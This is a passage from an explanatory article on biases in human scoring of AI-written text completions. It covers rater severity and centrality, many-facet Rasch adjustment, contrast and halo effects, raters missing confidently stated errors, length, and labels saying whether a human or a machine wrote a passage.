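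| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater misses that Sherry Turkle teaches at MIT, not Stanford | Correct the score |
| Unclear rule | Raters disagree about how lively a completion can be before it clashes with a stiff context | Rewrite the rule and score again |
| Taste | One rater likes plain prose and the other likes ornate prose | Keep both scores |

A team can often find out why two raters disagree by asking them to read each other's reasons. A rater who missed a false fact will usually admit it on seeing the source, while raters who understood a rule differently will argue about the rule. If they agree on the facts and the rule but still prefer different completions, they have different tastes, and forcing them to agree would only hide what readers think.

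Random slips mostly cancel out over hundreds of scores. A bias doesn't, because it pushes scores in the same direction every time.

### Harsh raters and cautious raters

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) describe two common rater habits: *severity*, which means giving lower scores than other raters regardless of the text's quality, and *centrality*, which means keeping to the middle of the scale. Both can occur under the gap-filling guideline because it defines its higher scores loosely.

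Raters can differ greatly in severity. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams working with and without AI, the harshest of four raters gave an average score of 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero. But all four raters scored every submission, so their severity affected every team equally and cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. The raters' scores for the teams correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.55, so agreement was far from perfect but much better than alpha suggests.

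Feng and colleagues' gap-filling study has the same protection within each passage, because each rater scored all nine completions.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much this design helps. They simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, then checked how often a repeat study preserved every significant difference between translation systems. Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document made rankings much more stable than assigning translations without this rule, and roughly doubled stability for English to German. Giving each rater equally many translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though usually less.

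The protection is only partial in gap-filling, because the guideline allows scores below 3 only for completions with a named fault. Suppose three completions without such a fault deserve a 5, a 4 and a 3. A rater who is one point harsher gives the first two a 4 and a 3 but must also give the third a 3, so the second and third are tied despite differing in quality. Harsh raters therefore shrink the differences between good models, even if they never reverse them.

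Centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale, shrinks the differences between a rater's scores, which gives a rater who uses more of the scale more influence over the average. If one rater gives two completions a 5 and a 3, and a more central rater gives them a 3 and a 4, the first completion wins by 4 to 3.5, although the second rater preferred the other one.

A simple remedy is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that hadn't given all the outputs for a document to one rater. It would also be risky for the gap-filling scores alone, because the average rater scored fewer than four passages and someone whose passages were difficult would look harsh.

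Riley and colleagues also found that, for a fixed budget, rating twice as many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating each document twice. By that logic, the 1,206 gap-filling scores should have covered 134 passages with one rater each, instead of 67 with two. But a second rater can catch a false fact that the first one missed, and without any double scoring nobody can measure agreement between raters. Having a second rater score perhaps a third of the passages would be a reasonable compromise.

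### Estimating severity and quality together

The *many-facet Rasch model* estimates the quality of the completions, the severity of the raters and the difficulty of the criteria from all the scores at once. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a version of it to ratings of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. It can be written like this:

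ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

- P_k is the probability that the rater gives the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the completion.
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater, with higher values for harsher raters.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters seldom give high scores for emotion, emotion has a high δ.
- τ_k (tau) is the threshold for the score k, which shows how hard it is to get k instead of k − 1.

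Feng and colleagues collected one overall score, so there is only one criterion and δ can be set to zero. Suppose the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The formula then gives these expected scores:

| Quality minus severity (θ − ρ) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 |

Suppose a harsh rater, with a severity of 1, gives a completion a 3. We expect a score of 3 when quality minus severity is zero, so the best estimate of the completion's quality is 1. We would expect an average rater, with a severity of zero, to give it 3.5, which is the adjusted score. If a lenient rater with a severity of −1 had given the 3, the estimated quality would be −1 and the adjusted score 2.5. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language learners' writing, calculates adjusted scores in a similar way and calls them fair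 averages. One score is weak evidence, so in practice the model would combine every score a completion received.

The adjusted score of 2.5 shows a problem with using the model on the whole gap-filling scale. A completion either has a fault or doesn't, however lenient its rater was. Worse, a rater who gives many 2s may be the only one who looks up facts. The model would treat this rater as harsh and raise the scores of completions that contain errors. Teams should first check the evidence to decide which completions have faults, then fit the model only to the scores from 3 to 5.

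The model can compare two raters only if shared completions link them, either directly or through other raters. In the translation data, seven raters worked on English to German in rotating groups of three, so raters A, B and C scored one batch, B, C and D scored the next, and so on until everyone was linked. For English to Chinese, three raters scored one half of the documents and three others scored the rest, so nothing linked the two groups. If one group gave lower scores, it might have been harsher or its documents might have been harder to translate, and we can't tell which from the scores without a further assumption.

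In the gap-filling study, 36 raters scored 67 passages, with two raters per passage. Linking 36 raters takes at least 35 shared passages, so 67 would probably be enough if the pairings kept changing. If the same two people always worked together, the raters would form 18 unconnected pairs. Feng and colleagues don't report the pairings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per text and overlap between raters, but having all the raters score the same trial set before they start would link everyone with less work.

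Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a version of the model on OpenAI's older collection of human ratings of news summaries, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources. Their version gives each rater separate thresholds. A rater who avoids extreme scores has thresholds that are far apart, because a summary must be much better to get the top score from that rater and much worse to get the bottom one. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and even the human-written summaries.

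This shows that an adjustment can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is right. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article, so simple differences in severity should already have cancelled out. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because they couldn't estimate a version that included all the sources. Separate fits don't automatically share a scale, so some of the change in ranking may come from the fitting and not from the raters.

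Even a well-linked Rasch model leaves a lot unexplained. When Cong and colleagues fitted theirs to eight human raters' scores on 1,600 summaries, its predictions had a root mean square error of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. One reason may be that the usual models assume a rater is always equally strict. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the assumptions that severity is the same for every text and doesn't depend on reading order. A rater would violate the first by being harsh only about ornate prose, and the second by becoming stricter when tired.

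### Nine completions at once

When one rater scores all nine completions of a passage, each score may depend on the other eight. A decent completion can look dull after a brilliant one and impressive after a bad one, which psychologists call a *contrast effect*. In 1982, John Daly and Fran Dickson-Markman showed that readers gave a middling essay a higher mark after several poor essays than after several good ones.

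The reference completion should weaken the effect in gap-filling because it gives raters a fixed standard for every passage. It can't remove the effect, because raters still have to remember how good the reference was while reading one completion after another.

Showing raters several texts at once can still be worthwhile. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, cite earlier research in which raters agreed best when they saw several outputs for the same input and scored each one separately. But they showed raters only two at a time, because they expected five to tire them and make them less attentive.

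With three responses on each screen, the grouping and order of the nine completions could affect the scores a great deal, but neither Tsinghua paper reports them. Suppose a completion loses 0.3 points when it comes right after one by the strongest model. If the form always used the same order, the same model would lose 0.3 points on every passage, and adding more passages or raters wouldn't remove the bias. If the order were randomized each time, each of the other eight models would come right after the strongest one a ninth of the time and lose about 0.03 points on average, so their ranking relative to one another wouldn't change.

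The team needs to shuffle the list of completions rather than rotate it. Rotating it by one place each time puts every model in every position, but each model nearly always follows the same neighbour. The second rater could also read the nine completions in the reverse of the first rater's order. If early completions consistently scored higher than late ones, the team would see it in the difference between the two raters' scores.

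Shuffling doesn't make scores comparable across different sets of models. A completion that earned a 4 among eight others from 2024 might earn a 3 among eight from late 2026, even from the same rater with the same reference. A team that wants to add a new model later should mix some of the old completions into the new sets and check whether their scores have changed.

The most thorough remedy for the contrast effect would be for the same rater to score the nine completions on separate occasions, with other passages in between. For an average passage, the rater would have to reread the context and the reference each time, reading about 26,000 characters instead of 6,300. Given the extra reading, this would make sense for a small sample of passages, to measure how large the effect is.

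### Good style and the halo effect

A rater who enjoys a completion may also judge it more consistent and accurate than it is. This is the *halo effect*, in which one good or bad quality affects the judgement of the others. It is a particular risk in gap-filling because the rater reads for pleasure and for faults at the same time.

Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to check pairs of model outputs for errors, and to judge facts regardless of the request. Some pairs included an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an output's facts false, but workers reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in these mismatched outputs. They didn't report more repetition or worse formatting, so they weren't simply marking everything down.

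Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a low opinion of the whole output and then expected to find errors in it. Alternatively, some workers may have ignored the instructions and counted statements as false if they didn't fit the prompt. For instance, they might have marked the number of megapixels as wrong because the output described the wrong camera. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, but either one would make the workers' error counts unreliable.

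The gap-filling guideline guards against the halo effect by having raters look for faults before they compare the quality of the writing. Checking for faults first probably does influence their scores. In the same study, one group of workers checked for listed errors before giving an overall score, while another gave only an overall score. The first group's overall scores were more closely related to nearly all the listed errors. Hosking and colleagues treat this as a bias, which it is if the aim is to measure what people naturally prefer. But it is useful for gap-filling, where a fault is supposed to fail a completion.

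A rater can decide on reading a completion that it deserves a 5, and then put little effort into looking for faults. Having one person look for faults and another assign the score would prevent this. A cheaper option is to have one rater check the facts in all nine completions before judging the style of any of them.

The form could also separate finding a fault from judging how serious it is. In their study of emotional support, Chi and colleagues first asked raters whether a reply contained a certain behaviour, and had them rate its severity from 1 to 4 only if it did. Researchers can then tell whether a rater missed the behaviour or noticed it but thought it minor. In gap-filling, they would need to correct missed errors, and to write a clearer rule where raters disagreed about how serious an error was.

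### Confident mistakes

Hosking and colleagues' strongest evidence of bias concerns factual errors. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowd workers checked the outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Texts in which workers found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
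|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers missed most of the errors in every group except perhaps the cautious one. They reported errors three times as often in cautious texts as in assertive ones, while the researchers found them half as often. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, counts so small that the true error rates might not differ. But equal rates wouldn't explain why workers reported more errors in the cautious texts.

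Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported, so a confident tone seems to be a bigger problem. The models date from 2023 and made far more mistakes than current ones do, but the bias is in the readers, so better models don't make it obsolete. Rarer mistakes may even be harder to catch, because raters who seldom find one have less reason to keep looking.

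Gap-filling makes this bias hard to avoid. A completion has to match the tone of the passage, and commentaries and speeches are usually confident. A model that hedged would lose marks for inconsistency, so completions state nearly every fact without qualification. Completion C's mistake about Turkle's university is even easier to miss because it appears in a sentence about something else.

Telling raters to check facts isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues asked workers to use Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence for each pair of outputs they checked. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Few people could read two texts, look for seven or more kinds of error and verify several facts in that time.

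A better form would ask raters to list each claim that could be false and link to a source that confirms or refutes it. The team could also plant a wrong date in a good completion, stating it confidently for half the raters and hesitantly for the other half. Comparing how many raters in each half caught the error would show how much the wording affects detection for these raters and texts.

### Length

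*HoWToBench* reports a correlation of 0.38 between answer length and score, but only for its automatic scorer. This can't confirm the common suspicion that human raters give longer answers better scores just for being longer. Feng and colleagues don't report the correlation for their human raters, though they could calculate it from the scores they have.

The correlation between length and score could easily be different for human raters than for the automatic method. Under the raters' guideline, a problem in any one sentence can fail the whole completion, so each extra sentence adds a risk that doesn't exist with the automatic method's weighted average. But a longer completion also has more room for the vivid detail that earns a 5.

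Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers gave higher quality scores to longer outputs, up to the point where the outputs became repetitive. This is a correlation, and the longer outputs may have been more useful. In gap-filling, for example, a completion that replaces six paragraphs with two sentences usually deserves a low score because it leaves out something the passage needs.

A team could test whether raters reward length itself by adding two accurate but unnecessary sentences to some completions, then showing the longer versions to half the raters and the originals to the other half. If the longer versions scored higher, the raters would be rewarding padding. The team could then remind raters not to reward extra words or mark a completion down for differing in length from the reference. Using a formula to correct the scores for length would be a mistake, because it would also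 penalise models whose longer completions are better.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Raters know from the gap-filling guideline that a model wrote responses A, B and C. They can also guess, usually correctly, that a person wrote the reference.

Labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote a passage influence how people judge it. In 2025 Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct labels and others saw them swapped. The labels shifted readers' preferences by about 14 percentage points towards whichever version they believed was human.

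If raters in the gap-filling study marked all AI text down equally, the ranking of the nine models would stay the same, but the comparison with the reference would be biased against them. A completion as good as the reference might get a 3 instead of a 4, and the models would seem further from professional writers than they are.

A rater who has seen hundreds of chatbot answers may recognise a phrase chatbots often use, or a tidy closing sentence, and score the completion lower for it. Part of that penalty is legitimate, since a cliché is a fault in anyone's writing. The penalty becomes a bias when the rater would have accepted the same sentence from a human writer. This bias would distort the ranking of models if some sound more like AI than others.

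Feng and colleagues compared human and model texts blind when choosing references, and the scoring could have been closer to blind too. The team could pay a writer to fill some of the gaps and tell raters truthfully that each set may include human work. Hiding the original among the completions wouldn't work, because raters would recognise it from the reference beside it. The writer's completions would also show what score these raters give good human writing when it isn't labelled as the reference.

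### Keeping every score

Averaging raters' scores hides their disagreement, although Feng and colleagues say that averaging each completion's two scores preserves "the diversity of human judgments". Suppose every rater gives one model's completions a 4, while half the raters give another model's completions a 5 and the other half give them a 3. Both models average 4.0, and only the individual scores show the difference. A developer who needs a safe choice for official speeches would want the first model, and a magazine with a distinctive style might want the second.

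Researchers in other fields have started to analyse such disagreements instead of just averaging the scores. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a method for analysing judgements of how racist a text is, which sorts annotators into groups that share a perspective and gives each text a separate score from each group. A similar analysis of gap-filling might find that one group of raters rewards ornate language, another rewards restraint, and the two rank the models differently.

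The existing data probably couldn't reveal groups of raters with different tastes. With two raters per completion, a 5 and a 3 might reflect different tastes or one rater's lapse of attention. Finding groups would require many raters to score the same texts. If all 36 raters scored the nine completions of one passage, that would add at most 324 scores to the study. Some of them could score the same completions again a month later. Their tastes should mostly stay the same, while scores that came from carelessness would change at random.

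LLM judges seem to be a poor guide to where people will disagree. Cong and colleagues measured how far each summary's scores differed from the Rasch model's predictions, separately for human raters and 17 small open-weight LLMs. The two sets of deviations correlated at only 0.15. People had more trouble than the LLMs scoring coherence consistently, but less trouble with factual consistency with the source. Much larger LLMs might match people better, but until someone shows this, an LLM is a poor choice for deciding which completions need a third rater.

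A rater whose scores don't fit the others' may still be a good rater. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the Rasch measurement principle that a poor fit is information about the raters, the items or the quality under study, and that researchers shouldn't just adjust the model until it goes away. In gap-filling, the errors that raters name help to explain a poor fit. If an unusual rater's low scores are based on real factual errors, the other raters have missed something. If the rater mostly complains of an inconsistent tone, the rule on tone may be unclear. If the unusual scores are all between 3 and 5, the difference is most likely a matter of taste.

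Publishing all the scores makes it easier to cherry-pick. A company could search the data for the group of raters who liked its model best and advertise that group's ranking. The team collecting the scores can limit this by announcing its main ranking method beforehand. Anyone can then compare a flattering ranking with the one that method produces.
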